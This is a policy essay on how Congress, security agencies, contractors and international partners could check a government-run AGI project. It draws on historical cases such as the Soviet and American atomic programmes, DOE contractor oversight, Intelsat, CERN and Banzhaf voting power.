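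In November, House members from both parties launched an AI caucus that is supposed to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. Lau and colleagues say the caucus will use members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened. That may work for an incident at a private company, but in a secret project, a contact who talked to the caucus without permission could go to prison.

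Congress would do better to put its own staff inside the project, with access to test results as they came in. It could also require a report before each large training run, followed by a 30-day wait. For the 100-day runs that Berg and Ho assume, the wait would make each cycle 30% longer, which a project racing China would probably call unacceptable. To stop a run, Congress would still have to pass a law within those 30 days, probably over the president's veto.

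Congress could authorise the project for three months at a time and forbid new training runs unless both chambers voted to continue. The president would then have to win each vote, and delay in Congress would hold up the project instead of letting it continue. However, a minority of senators could halt the project by filibuster for reasons unrelated to AI. Members might also approve every extension without much thought, for fear of losing the race to AGI.

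The NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records suggests that putting an expiry date on a law helps Congress check a secret programme only if members know what they are renewing. Congress extended the law the NSA relied on in 2010 and 2011, when most members knew little about the programme. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed it in 2013. When the law came up for renewal again in June 2015, Congress let it lapse for a day and then passed a new version that banned the bulk collection.

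## Security services in charge

The NSA could hide its phone-records programme for years partly because it both ran the programme and guarded the secret. A security service in charge of a national AGI project would likewise decide who could see the work, and it would investigate anyone who complained. It would probably also write the reports on foreign rivals that justified the project's budget. The Soviet Union ran its atomic bomb project in roughly this way.

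### Beria's atomic project

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a Special Committee to build a Soviet bomb. Its chairman was Lavrentiy Beria, who had led the NKVD, the ministry of secret police and labour camps, since 1938. Under the committee, the new First Chief Directorate ran the mines, factories and laboratories. Boris Vannikov headed the directorate. Beria's police had arrested him in 1941, then released him when he was needed for the war. His deputy, Avraami Zavenyagin, was an NKVD general who had built mines and smelters with prison labour.

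Beria gave up control of the NKVD in January 1946, and rivals soon controlled the security ministry, so he didn't formally head the secret police for most of the project. But he remained a deputy head of government, and the interior ministry kept supplying the project with guards and prisoners. He also oversaw the collection of atomic intelligence from abroad. He used the stolen reports to check up on his scientists, most of whom didn't know the reports existed.

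The CIA estimated in 1950 that between 330,000 and 460,000 people worked on the project, including miners in eastern Europe. Prisoners did much of the building. Some who had worked at the secret weapons laboratory were exiled to the far north-east when their sentences ended, because they knew where it was. Other prisoners were specialists, such as the geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Resovsky, who nearly starved in a camp before Zavenyagin's staff found him and put him to work on the effects of radiation.

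Informers reported on the free staff, and an official at each major site reported directly to Beria. Yet the scientists could sometimes say things that would have ruined other people. When a security commission questioned the physicist Lev Altshuler, he said he disagreed with the party's rejection of genetics. Zavenyagin wanted to remove him, but Yuli Khariton, the chief weapons designer, telephoned Beria. Beria asked only whether Khariton needed Altshuler very much. Khariton said yes, and Altshuler stayed.

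The bomb project may have protected Soviet physics as a whole. In 1949 party philosophers were preparing a conference to condemn relativity and quantum mechanics, a year after a similar meeting had crushed genetics. David Holloway recounts in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, told Beria that rejecting those theories would mean giving up the bomb. Stalin cancelled the conference and supposedly said of the physicists, "We can always shoot them later." Holloway heard the story second-hand, but the cancellation is well documented.

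Pyotr Kapitsa's case shows that this protection was limited. He was one of two physicists on the Special Committee, and in November 1945 he complained to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who waved the baton without understanding the score. Stalin let him leave the committee and reportedly forbade Beria to harm him. Kapitsa still lost the directorship of his institute in 1946 and spent several years working in a shed at his country house.

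Beria's physicists were still needed after 1949 because Stalin wanted better bombs, and this protected them. Scientists in an AGI project would lose that protection as soon as the AI could do their work.

Khariton detested what Beria stood for but thought the work had moved much faster under him than under Vyacheslav Molotov, who had supervised it during the war. The project tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, almost exactly four years after Stalin created the committee. It is hard to say how much of this speed came from police methods, because the project also had the American design, first claim on the whole economy and some excellent physicists. Fear may have made the project less inventive. The leadership preferred a copy of a bomb known to work, and the scientists did not test their own design, which was about half as heavy and nearly twice as powerful, until 1951.

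Secrecy also made it easier to hide harm to the public. From 1949 the plutonium plant in the Urals poured radioactive waste into the Techa river, and for about two years nobody warned the villagers who drank from it.

### The charge about the hydrogen bomb

After Stalin died in March 1953, Beria took over a ministry that combined the police and the security service. His colleagues feared that he would turn it against them. On 26 June they had army officers arrest him at a meeting in the Kremlin. They needed the army because Beria's troops guarded the building.

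The Central Committee of the Communist Party met from 2 to 7 July to hear the case against Beria. Georgy Malenkov, the head of the government, said Beria had decided to explode a hydrogen bomb without telling the party leadership or the government. Zavenyagin said officials had drafted a government order on the test for Malenkov to sign, and that Beria had crossed out Malenkov's name and signed it himself.

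Beria's accusers are poor witnesses. They needed to justify having already arrested him, and they also called him an agent of foreign capitalists without good evidence. Zavenyagin had worked under Beria for years and had good reason to distance himself from him. Nobody at the meeting defended Beria, and in December a special court tried him without a defence lawyer and had him shot.

Malenkov knew that the hydrogen bomb existed. He was an original member of the Special Committee, and Stalin's government had ordered work on the weapon in February 1950. On 8 August 1953 he told the Soviet parliament that the Americans no longer had a monopoly on it. The test took place four days later, under the program's new leadership.

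Zavenyagin's narrower claim, that Beria kept his colleagues out of the final decision, is more believable. It is specific, the other officials involved could have contradicted it, and it fits how Beria had run the project under Stalin. It does not show that Beria meant to use the bomb to seize power. But if it is true, Beria could approve the test of a new kind of weapon on his own while the head of the government waited for a document that never reached him.

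On the day of the arrest, the leaders abolished the Special Committee and moved the atomic project into a new Ministry of Medium Machine Building, a name that concealed its work. The minister, Vyacheslav Malyshev, was an engineer who had run tank production during the war. Vannikov and Zavenyagin became his deputies, and Zavenyagin succeeded Malyshev in 1955, so the reform changed the top of the organisation more than the rest. It mainly took the bomb project out of police control. In 1954 the leadership also moved state security from the interior ministry to a new committee, the KGB, under close party control.

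Malenkov, Nikita Khrushchev and the others had planned Beria's arrest in private conversations, and he apparently didn't find out. An AGI that could read every message in Moscow and notice unusual meetings might have warned him, and the army would then have been much less use to the plotters.

### Soldiers or civilians

In 1945 the United States had to decide whether to keep atomic energy under wartime management. The War Department's lawyers drafted a bill, which Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced on 3 October. A part-time commission of nine would have set policy, and a full-time administrator would have run the program. Serving military officers could have held any of these posts, and the bill set long prison sentences for breaking its security rules.

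May's committee tried to end its hearings after one day. Many scientists from the wartime laboratories, who had been preparing to discuss their work in public again, were furious. They went to Washington, briefed members of Congress and formed what became the Federation of American Scientists. May allowed a second day of hearings. President Truman withdrew his initial support for the bill, partly because his advisers thought it would give the president too little control over the administrator. The bill could therefore be criticized both for giving soldiers too much power and for giving the elected commander-in-chief too little.

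Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December. It proposed five full-time civilian commissioners, whom the president would appoint with the Senate's consent. But in February 1946 Americans learned that a Soviet spy ring had been operating in Canada, and support for strict secrecy grew. Senators added a Military Liaison Committee, which could take objections to the heads of the armed services and through them to the president. They also changed a section on sharing information into one on controlling it. Anyone who passed on atomic secrets with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. Truman signed the bill on 1 August 1946, and the Atomic Energy Commission took over at the start of 1947.

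Civilian control made a practical difference. The Commission kept custody of the bombs at first, and in July 1948 Truman refused the military's request to take them over. The military therefore trained to use weapons that the Commission made and held. It began to get its own stock in 1951, during the Korean War.

But civilian control didn't make the programme open. In December 1949 the Commission's plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington state, deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air in a secret experiment. People who lived nearby didn't find out until 1986.

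### Oppenheimer's clearance

Under the 1946 law, the FBI investigated people's character, associations and loyalty, and the Commission decided whether to give them access to secrets. In 1947 the Commission cleared Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, who had a long record of left-wing friends. He then chaired its main scientific advisory committee. In October 1949 the committee unanimously advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, but Truman ordered work on the bomb.

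In November 1953 William Borden, who had recently left the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. Most of his evidence had been in the files for years. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secret material, and the Atomic Energy Commission suspended his clearance. Its chairman was now Lewis Strauss, whom Oppenheimer had opposed on the hydrogen bomb and once mocked in front of Congress.

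A three-man board heard the case in April and May 1954. Its members spent a week reading the FBI's file beforehand. Oppenheimer's lawyers never saw the file and had to leave the room when the discussion became classified. The FBI listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and sent reports to Strauss. Most of the written charges concerned communists Oppenheimer had known, but one said he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and discouraged others from working on it.

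The board found Oppenheimer loyal and discreet but recommended, by two votes to one, against restoring his clearance. The majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "disturbing". The Commission agreed by four votes to one on 29 June, a day before his consulting contract would have expired. Its main opinion based the decision on his associations and "defects" of character rather than his conduct over the bomb.

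The case did involve a real security problem. In 1943 a friend had sounded Oppenheimer out about passing information to the Soviet Union. He refused, but he reported the approach late and then lied to army security officers about it. A strict official could have dismissed him for that in 1943. By 1954 the government had known about the lie for more than ten years and had kept taking his advice, so it is hard to believe the lie alone ended his career. In 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, cancelled the 1954 decision because the Commission had broken its own rules.

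Strauss ran a civilian agency, so putting civilians in charge doesn't by itself protect people who disagree. Revoking their clearances is a convenient weapon against them because it ends both their jobs and their access to the evidence for their side of the argument. Courts offer little help, because the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance and that judges should generally leave these decisions to the executive. A researcher in an AGI project who thought the next training run was unsafe would know this when deciding whether to speak up.

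### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, led by the American intelligence chief Jay Clayton, is very different from Beria's project because it coordinates policy and does not build AI. Clayton is also not a career intelligence officer. He was previously a federal prosecutor in New York and chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

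Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members of the Super Intelligence Force, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Under its charter, the Force will reportedly consider whether AI laboratories should be legally required to report security breaches to the government. But its recommendations on responding to incidents are limited to what agencies can do under their existing powers, Cybernews reports. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the Force had no lasting strategy backed by congressional authority.

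The Force first met on 15 October, so its 120 days should end on 12 February 2027. It set up three committees, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The Pentagon's technology chief leads the one on reporting and response, which will design a system for laboratories to warn the government about hacks and other incidents. The other two cover critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The Force also commissioned the president's science advisers to study AI's risks. It discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

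The Force doesn't seem to have published its report yet, but the White House has published accounts of its meetings, most recently one on 3 December with the companies behind the September accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January and will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then. These are deadlines for promises the companies had already made voluntarily.

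Clayton is now also acting national cyber director. Trump dismissed Sean Cairncross from the post in November, and Clayton is filling it until the Senate confirms a successor, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. He and Cairncross had led the working group on the accord together, so he now holds both of their offices. He also oversees 18 intelligence agencies, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump names Jay Clayton acting national cyber director*. The arrangement is temporary, and none of his three jobs lets him give orders to an AI company. But if the government started a national project, his office would be an obvious place to put it.

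The Justice Department has its own AI task force, which is the department's main point of contact with Clayton's task force. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it can ask prosecutors to notify it before they open an AI investigation or bring charges. Such notice should stop two offices from pursuing the same case, but it would also tell an administration early about any case against a company it wanted to protect.

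### What the agencies know

The best argument for giving security agencies a large role is that they have experience the AI companies lack. They steal other countries' secrets, so they know how a foreign service would try to steal a model. They can vet staff, run secure buildings and learn of an attack from a source inside the foreign service planning it. American codebreakers identified Klaus Fuchs by decrypting old Soviet telegrams, which no company security department could have done.

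Security services also have practice handling dangerous information. On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other agencies said AI companies had recently told them about discoveries that weaken some of the encryption now in use. The agencies studied the discoveries with the companies and concluded that they posed no immediate and widespread threat. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes that the statement didn't name the affected systems. Naming them could have helped criminals, but withholding the names meant outsiders couldn't check the agencies' conclusion.

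This kind of cooperation doesn't require an agency to own the AI, and the companies involved can remain separate. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), eight companies agreed in May 2026 to put their systems on the military's classified networks.

The agencies' own security record is mixed. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA. North Korean hackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. In the late 1980s the FBI asked Robert Hanssen to help find a Soviet spy in its ranks. Hanssen was the spy, and the FBI did not catch him until 2001.

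A security agency that ran an AGI project would have to investigate itself, and its director would suffer from any scandal it found. It would make more sense for security agencies to protect the project while a different department decided what to build. People who lost their clearances could appeal to a panel outside both the agencies and that department. Oppenheimer had a hearing, but Lewis Strauss's Atomic Energy Commission chose the board, so somebody other than the project's leaders would have to appoint the panel.

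## Contractors inside a government project

Whichever department led a national AGI project, companies would probably do most of the work. They employ the researchers, own the training code and control most of the data centres. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, by the Washington think tank IFP, points out that companies often have more computing power, talent and money than federal science does. The Department of Energy (DOE), an obvious candidate to supervise a project, also shrank by more than 3,500 staff in 2025, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General (2025).

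The government could buy its own data centres. The administration asked for $46 billion to spend on government-owned AI infrastructure in 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is about a sixteenth of what four technology companies planned to invest in 2026, and Congress may never approve it. Even with the money, the government would need people who know how to train a frontier model.

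### From Hanford to the national laboratories

The government owns and pays for a contractor-operated laboratory, but a company or university employs the staff and runs it. General Groves built much of the Manhattan Project this way. In late 1942 he asked the chemical company DuPont to design, build and run the plutonium plant at Hanford. According to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, the government paid DuPont's costs plus a fee of one dollar, kept the patents and protected the company against losses. DuPont wanted no profit because critics had called it a "merchant of death" after the First World War.

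DuPont insisted on complete control, so the Chicago physicists who had worked out the process had to accept a lesser role. This turned out well because DuPont's engineers gave each reactor about 500 more fuel channels than the physicists thought it needed. When the first reactor shut down in September 1944 because a by-product was absorbing its neutrons, the extra channels provided enough fuel to restart it.

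The University of California ran Los Alamos from 1943 and employed Oppenheimer and his scientists. Today companies, universities and nonprofits run 16 of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories.

DuPont was an unusually easy contractor to manage because it didn't want to profit from atomic weapons or stay in the business. An AI company would want to profit from AGI and keep developing it, and its shareholders would expect it to do both.

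### How a contractor captures its customer

An agency is captured when it ends up serving a company it is supposed to supervise. This can happen because officials can't judge the company's work, can't replace the company, hope to work for it, or let it help decide what they buy.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has kept DOE's contractor management on its High Risk List since 1990. GAO's *DOE Contracting* (2026) examines the office that cleans up old nuclear sites. The office spends about 95% of its $8 billion budget on contracts, and its contractors employ more than 25,000 people. Officials rely heavily on each contractor's own system for finding and fixing problems. At Hanford, a contractor's review found that it had improperly closed nearly 40% of a sample of its most serious issues. The local DOE office had declared the contractor's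 system effective without defining "effective". In 2024, DOE reviewers found that four contractors had recorded hundreds of failures to meet nuclear safety requirements as optional improvements or suggestions. An AI company could record worrying test results in the same way.

Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium cores for nuclear bombs, shows how badly government oversight of a contractor can fail. Rockwell International ran the plant for the Department of Energy (DOE). In June 1989, more than 70 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided it, looking for evidence of environmental crimes. That October, the General Accounting Office found that the DOE's bonuses to Rockwell had not properly reflected the company's safety and environmental problems. In 1992, Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten crimes and paid $18.5 million. The DOE's ignorance was probably only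 part of the problem, because the grand jury also wanted to charge three DOE employees. Prosecutors refused to charge any individuals.

Replacing a contractor can be as hard as judging it. The government didn't hold a competition to run Los Alamos until 2005, after a series of security and purchasing scandals. The University of California won it in partnership with Bechtel and two other companies. In 2014 a drum of waste that Los Alamos had packed badly burst underground in the country's main store for such waste, which then closed for almost three years. The partnership lost its contract, but the university is part of the group that took over in 2018.

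SpaceX is also hard to replace. In June 2025 President Trump threatened to cancel Elon Musk's government contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire its Dragon capsule, then the only American spacecraft NASA could rely on to carry crews to the space station. Musk withdrew his threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials had reviewed the contracts and decided that the Pentagon and NASA could not do without most of them.

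The Space Force has awarded SpaceX $4.16 billion for tracking aircraft from orbit and $2.29 billion for a data network, both without competition, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). In November 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee objected and proposed extra money to bring in other suppliers. If the government had merged the AI companies into one project, it would have no other American AI supplier to pay.

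Officials may also favour a company because they hope to work for it. Darleen Druyun, a senior air force official, negotiated a job at Boeing while she was handling its plan to lease tanker aircraft to the air force for more than $20 billion. She later admitted accepting a higher price than she thought appropriate as a "parting gift" to Boeing, and she went to prison for nine months. Most moves from government to contractors are legal. GAO found that 14 large defence contractors employed more than 1,700 former senior and purchasing officials from the Pentagon in 2019. An AGI project might find it harder than the air force did to prevent such favouritism, because few people understand frontier models and companies can pay them many times a government salary.

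A contractor can influence what the government asks for. In 2002 the US Coast Guard hired a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman to modernise its fleet, a programme that grew to $24 billion. The joint venture helped decide what the Coast Guard needed, chose the suppliers (often its own parent companies) and certified much of the work itself. It first lengthened eight old patrol boats, but their hulls buckled, and the Coast Guard withdrew all eight in 2006 after spending about $96 million. An AI company with the same powers could decide how safe a model had to be and then certify that its own models met that standard.

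### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the closest current arrangement to a national AI project, though it applies AI to science and is not an AGI project. President Trump launched it in November 2025 with the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025). The Department of Energy is building a platform that gives researchers federal data, supercomputers and AI tools, and will train specialised scientific models. The research ranges from childhood cancer to parts for nuclear weapons.

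Stan reports in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (2026) that officials chose the first 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. By October there were 297, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

In July 2026 more than 15 agencies committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Kovac's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026) reports that the money will come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other existing agencies, while total federal research funding is set to fall in 2027. In Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), Darío Gil, the DOE official who leads Genesis, disputes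 reports that his office is diverting research money to it.

Companies have promised about $2.5 billion more in contributions such as computing and access to models, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* reports that Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. These gifts probably cost the companies less than their stated value. The companies may also gain future customers, since researchers who build their methods around one company's products can find it expensive to switch.

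Both chambers of Congress rejected a $1.2 billion request for a new DOE office for AI and quantum computing that would have supported Genesis. A Senate draft would limit Genesis-related spending in three DOE offices to about $468 million in 2027, and a stopgap law keeps the department's funding at 2026 levels until 11 December. The companies' pledges are more than five times the Senate figure, though they may cover several years. Genesis will depend more on its suppliers if Congress keeps it short of money.

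About 70 organisations have joined the Genesis consortium. They contribute computing, AI or expertise, and in return get access to the DOE's data, experts and facilities. According to the launch announcement, which the University of Washington quotes, the consortium is also responsible for promoting the DOE's calls for proposals and "tracking project successes". Companies were the largest group in the first 278 winning teams. So a company could help publicise the funding, receive some of it, and belong to the body that records how well the projects did.

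That doesn't show that anyone has captured Genesis. The DOE required large teams to include a company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all contribute, so the department could manage without any one of them.

### Could contractors restrain the government?

Contractors might protect the public from the government, because they can refuse orders, leave the project or leak information. DuPont asked Groves in September 1945 to find another company to run Hanford, and it left the next year although the secretary of war pleaded with it to stay. But General Electric took over and kept making plutonium.

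Refusals have had similarly limited effects. After the attacks of September 2001, the telephone company Qwest refused to give the National Security Agency its customers' call records without a court order, but the agency got records from other companies. In 2008 Congress gave immunity from lawsuits to companies that had helped with warrantless surveillance, which removed one of the main reasons a company might refuse next time. The government's promise to cover DuPont's losses had a similar effect, since a contractor that bears no losses has less reason to turn down dangerous work.

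As the government's only supplier, an AGI contractor would have much more power to refuse than DuPont or Qwest, but it could use this power to get more money or less supervision. When the government asked DuPont to build new reactors in 1950, the company demanded full responsibility for them and a letter from President Truman confirming that they were important.

Most leaks come from individual employees, often against their employer's wishes. Edward Snowden worked for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, which did not want to expose the NSA. James Stone, an engineer whom Rockwell had laid off, told the FBI about Rocky Flats. Rockwell had little reason to report the DOE, since the scandal would have hurt both.

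Contractors can also answer questions from Congress, but Trump has told them to notify the White House of such requests and coordinate with it, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House*. This would give the president warning of what a committee was looking for.

### Remedies that have worked

The Coast Guard took over management of its modernisation programme in 2007 and gave an independent ship-inspection body a larger role. It then bought a new class of patrol boats under its own contract, which have served since 2012. Costs elsewhere in the programme kept rising, but the Coast Guard no longer depended on its suppliers to judge whether their ships were sound.

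Better supervision has helped the DOE too. By 2013 GAO had removed the department's Office of Science and its projects costing less than $750 million from the High Risk List. But in March 2025 the energy secretary ordered changes that would reduce independent reviews and let lower-ranking officials approve projects of up to $300 million. According to Legis1, these changes could affect 66 projects already under way.

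A second supplier can be worth the extra cost. In 2014 NASA hired Boeing for $4.2 billion and SpaceX for $2.6 billion to build capsules for its astronauts. When Boeing's capsule developed thruster problems on its first flight with a crew, in 2024, NASA used a SpaceX capsule to bring the two astronauts home.

A government can have two competing suppliers within a national monopoly. In 1952 the US government opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, to compete with Los Alamos, and the two still review each other's warheads. A single AGI project could likewise have two teams under different contractors, each with enough computing power to test the other's models. Dividing the chips between them would lose some of the benefit of pooling them.

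Public ownership makes a contractor easier to replace. General Electric could take over at Hanford because the government owned the reactors and the patents. When a national laboratory changes operator, most of the staff stay and get a new employer. For an AGI project, the government would need similar rights to the model weights, training code and data centres, as well as contracts that let researchers move to the next operator. Genesis gives the government less of this protection. Its teams typically keep their inventions and give the government only the right to use them, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*.

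Government ownership of the weights also has a drawback, because a government that can easily replace a contractor can also replace one that refuses an improper order. If the government owned the weights and could keep the researchers, a president would have little to fear from a company that quit.

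## When one member dominates an international project

A president can replace a company that refuses an order more easily than he can replace an ally. That is much of the appeal of an international project, since each member could refuse to go along with a dangerous decision. But a state can formally share control and still have little influence if a stronger partner owns the plants, employs the staff or can carry on alone, as Britain found with the atomic bomb.

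### The Quebec Agreement

In 1941 British scientists were ahead of the Americans in atomic bomb research. President Roosevelt suggested that the two countries coordinate their work or even run it jointly, but Churchill took two months to answer and the chance passed. By the middle of 1942 the Americans had overtaken the British. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Churchill that Britain's early work was "a dwindling asset" and that it would soon have little to bring to a merger. American officials had come to the same conclusion, and within months they stopped sharing most of what they knew.

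Churchill won the partnership back the following August. In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), he and Roosevelt promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else "without each other's consent". A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would agree the programme of work and allocate scarce materials. In return, Churchill gave up any claim to postwar industrial benefits beyond what the president considered fair.

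Britain contributed its early research and some excellent physicists, four of whom led groups at Los Alamos. But the Americans owned the big plants and paid for nearly everything. The agreement provided for a full exchange of scientific research, but left information about large plants to "ad hoc arrangements" that the committee had to approve. General Groves used loopholes like this to keep secrets from his allies. For example, the British and Canadian laboratory in Montreal got no data from the plutonium reactors at Hanford.

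The consent clause did operate once, on 4 July 1945, when Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson gave Britain's agreement to the use of the bomb against Japan and the committee recorded it. Britain wanted the war to end too, so nobody learned what would have happened if Wilson had refused. He could not have stopped the attack himself, because the bombs, aircraft and crews were American.

The partnership broke down soon after the war. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". After Roosevelt died, American officials couldn't find their copy and had to ask the British for a photocopy. President Truman signed a new promise of "full and effective cooperation" in November 1945. But when Prime Minister Clement Attlee asked for help with plutonium reactors, Truman replied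 that this phrase covered only basic science, according to *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* by Arneson, the State Department's atomic adviser.

The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 then stopped most sharing with any country, including Britain. Its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, had never seen the Quebec Agreement until Churchill showed it to him in 1952. According to Hansard (1954), the official record of debates, Churchill told Parliament that McMahon had said at once that there would have been no such Act if the senators had known about the agreement. Churchill was attacking Attlee's government, so he had a reason to tell the story, but McMahon had also said in public that nobody had shown his committee the wartime agreements. Because Roosevelt and Churchill had kept the deal secret, it had no defenders in Congress.

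Britain still had uranium to bargain with. From July 1946 the two countries split new supplies of ore equally, so Britain piled up more than it could use while the American programme ran short. The Americans reopened negotiations late in 1947, and in January 1948 the two sides reached a new understanding. Under it the United States got most of the ore, and Britain got information in nine areas, as far as American law allowed. The understanding also replaced the Quebec Agreement, including the consent clause, so Britain lost its veto over the bomb in a deal that Attlee's government had accepted. In 1954 Attlee insisted that his government had abandoned nothing and blamed the Act, but the Act explains why the information stopped, not why Britain lost the veto. Churchill, by then prime minister again, told Parliament that Britain could no longer claim "any form of joint authority".

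Close cooperation resumed in 1958, after Britain had tested its own atomic and hydrogen bombs. A member of an AGI project might not be able to restore cooperation this way if it had given up independent frontier development to join, and it probably wouldn't have 12 years to do so.

### Intelsat's American manager

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States openly dominated the satellite consortium Intelsat and then gave up much of its control. In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company with three presidential appointees on its board of 15, to build a worldwide satellite system with other countries. When Intelsat began two years later, Comsat managed it and cast the American votes, just over 60% of the total.

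The founders based votes on expected use of the satellites, which they estimated from telephone traffic. They counted long-distance calls within a country as well as international ones, so calls to Hawaii and Puerto Rico increased the American share. New members together could receive at most 17% of the votes, and every founder's share would shrink in proportion, so the United States would always keep at least 50.5%.

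Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% on top of the American votes. Canada, Australia and Japan, which the United States had insisted on inviting as a counterweight to Europe, had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European member had to agree. But if the members were still deadlocked over a budget, contract or launch after 60 days, the threshold fell to 8.5%. The United States could then outvote every European member with the support of those three countries.

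In practice most decisions were unanimous. The members may have got on well, but a country that expects to lose a vote also has little reason to force one.

Managing the system gave Comsat influence beyond its voting power. It had ordered the first satellite before Intelsat existed, and its staff prepared the plans and contracts that the other members considered. American companies won most of the work because the members had agreed to choose suppliers on price and quality, and few foreign firms could compete.

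The other members still did fairly well. They received a return on their investment, free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data, and the right to own their ground stations. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. They negotiated as a bloc instead and got a promise that everyone would renegotiate the terms later.

This promise proved valuable. Talks began in 1969, and the members reached new agreements in 1971, which took effect in 1973. The agreements capped the American vote at 40%, gave each country one vote in a new assembly, and made it easier to set up regional satellite systems. Comsat had to hand over management by 1979. The new board could make important decisions against American wishes if all but three of its governors agreed.

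The Americans accepted this partly because they expected their technical lead to shrink. They cared most about the early decisions, such as which kind of satellite to use, and were willing to have less control later. They also needed other countries to allow ground stations and reserve radio frequencies.

MacAskill's draft treaty for an AGI consortium copies the idea, calling for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Europe had more to offer in 1969 than in 1964, but the other members of an AGI project might have much less to offer five years after it succeeded. If AI could do the work of their scientists and design better chips, the United States might no longer need them.

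### Equal votes at CERN

Each member state has one vote on CERN's council, although Germany pays about a fifth of the budget and some members pay less than 1%. Under the 1953 convention that set up the laboratory, it shall have "no concern with work for military requirements" and must make its results available. France and Switzerland host the machines but would gain little by seizing them, because physicists in other countries already have the results and a particle accelerator gives no decisive military advantage.

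Even at CERN, equal votes don't make the members equally powerful. In 1968 Britain refused to help pay for a large new accelerator. CERN's council approved the machine only in 1971, after its designers had made it cheaper and Britain had changed its mind. A large state can accept having one vote among many when it can decline to pay for projects it dislikes and its security isn't at stake. In an AGI project, its security would be at stake and it couldn't opt out of the parts it disliked. The project also couldn't publish its most important results without giving the AI away.

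### Software and spare parts

Eight countries joined the United States in developing the F-35 fighter, and Britain alone contributed about $2 billion. The partners own the jets they buy, but the United States kept the source code, and most of them depend on American software updates and a shared supply of spare parts.

In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme for buying Russian air-defence missiles. Turkish companies made more than 900 parts for the jet, and Turkey had already paid for aircraft that it never received. The United States found new suppliers, although this took time and money.

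A country that used a shared AGI over the internet would depend on the host more than an F-35 customer depends on the United States. The customer can keep its jets flying for a while with the spare parts it has in stock, but the host could cut off access to the AGI in seconds.

### What a vote is worth

A member's share of the votes can be a poor measure of its power. In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed counting how often each member's vote decides the outcome. His method starts with every combination of members that could win a vote. A member is decisive in a combination if it would lose without that member. The member's Banzhaf index is the number of combinations in which it is decisive, divided by the sum of those numbers for all members.

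Suppose a project has one member with 52 votes and four with 12 each. Under simple majority, the large member wins on its own, and the other four lose even if they unite, because together they have only 48 votes. The large member holds every decisive position, so its index is 100% and the others have zero.

Now suppose a decision needs 67 votes. The large member has 64 votes with one partner and 76 with two, so it needs at least two. It can choose two partners in six ways, three in four ways, and all four in one way, which makes 11 winning combinations. The large member is decisive in all 11. A small member is decisive only when the large one has exactly two partners, because losing either would then defeat the motion. Those six combinations contain 12 decisive positions for small members, or three each. The large member therefore holds 11 of the 23 decisive positions, about 48%, and each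 small member holds about 13%.

The large member also keeps a veto, because the others still can't reach 67 votes without it. The wording of a motion is therefore very important. If the project needs 67 votes to start a training run, any three small members can block it. If it needs 67 votes to stop a run under way, the large member can keep the run going alone.

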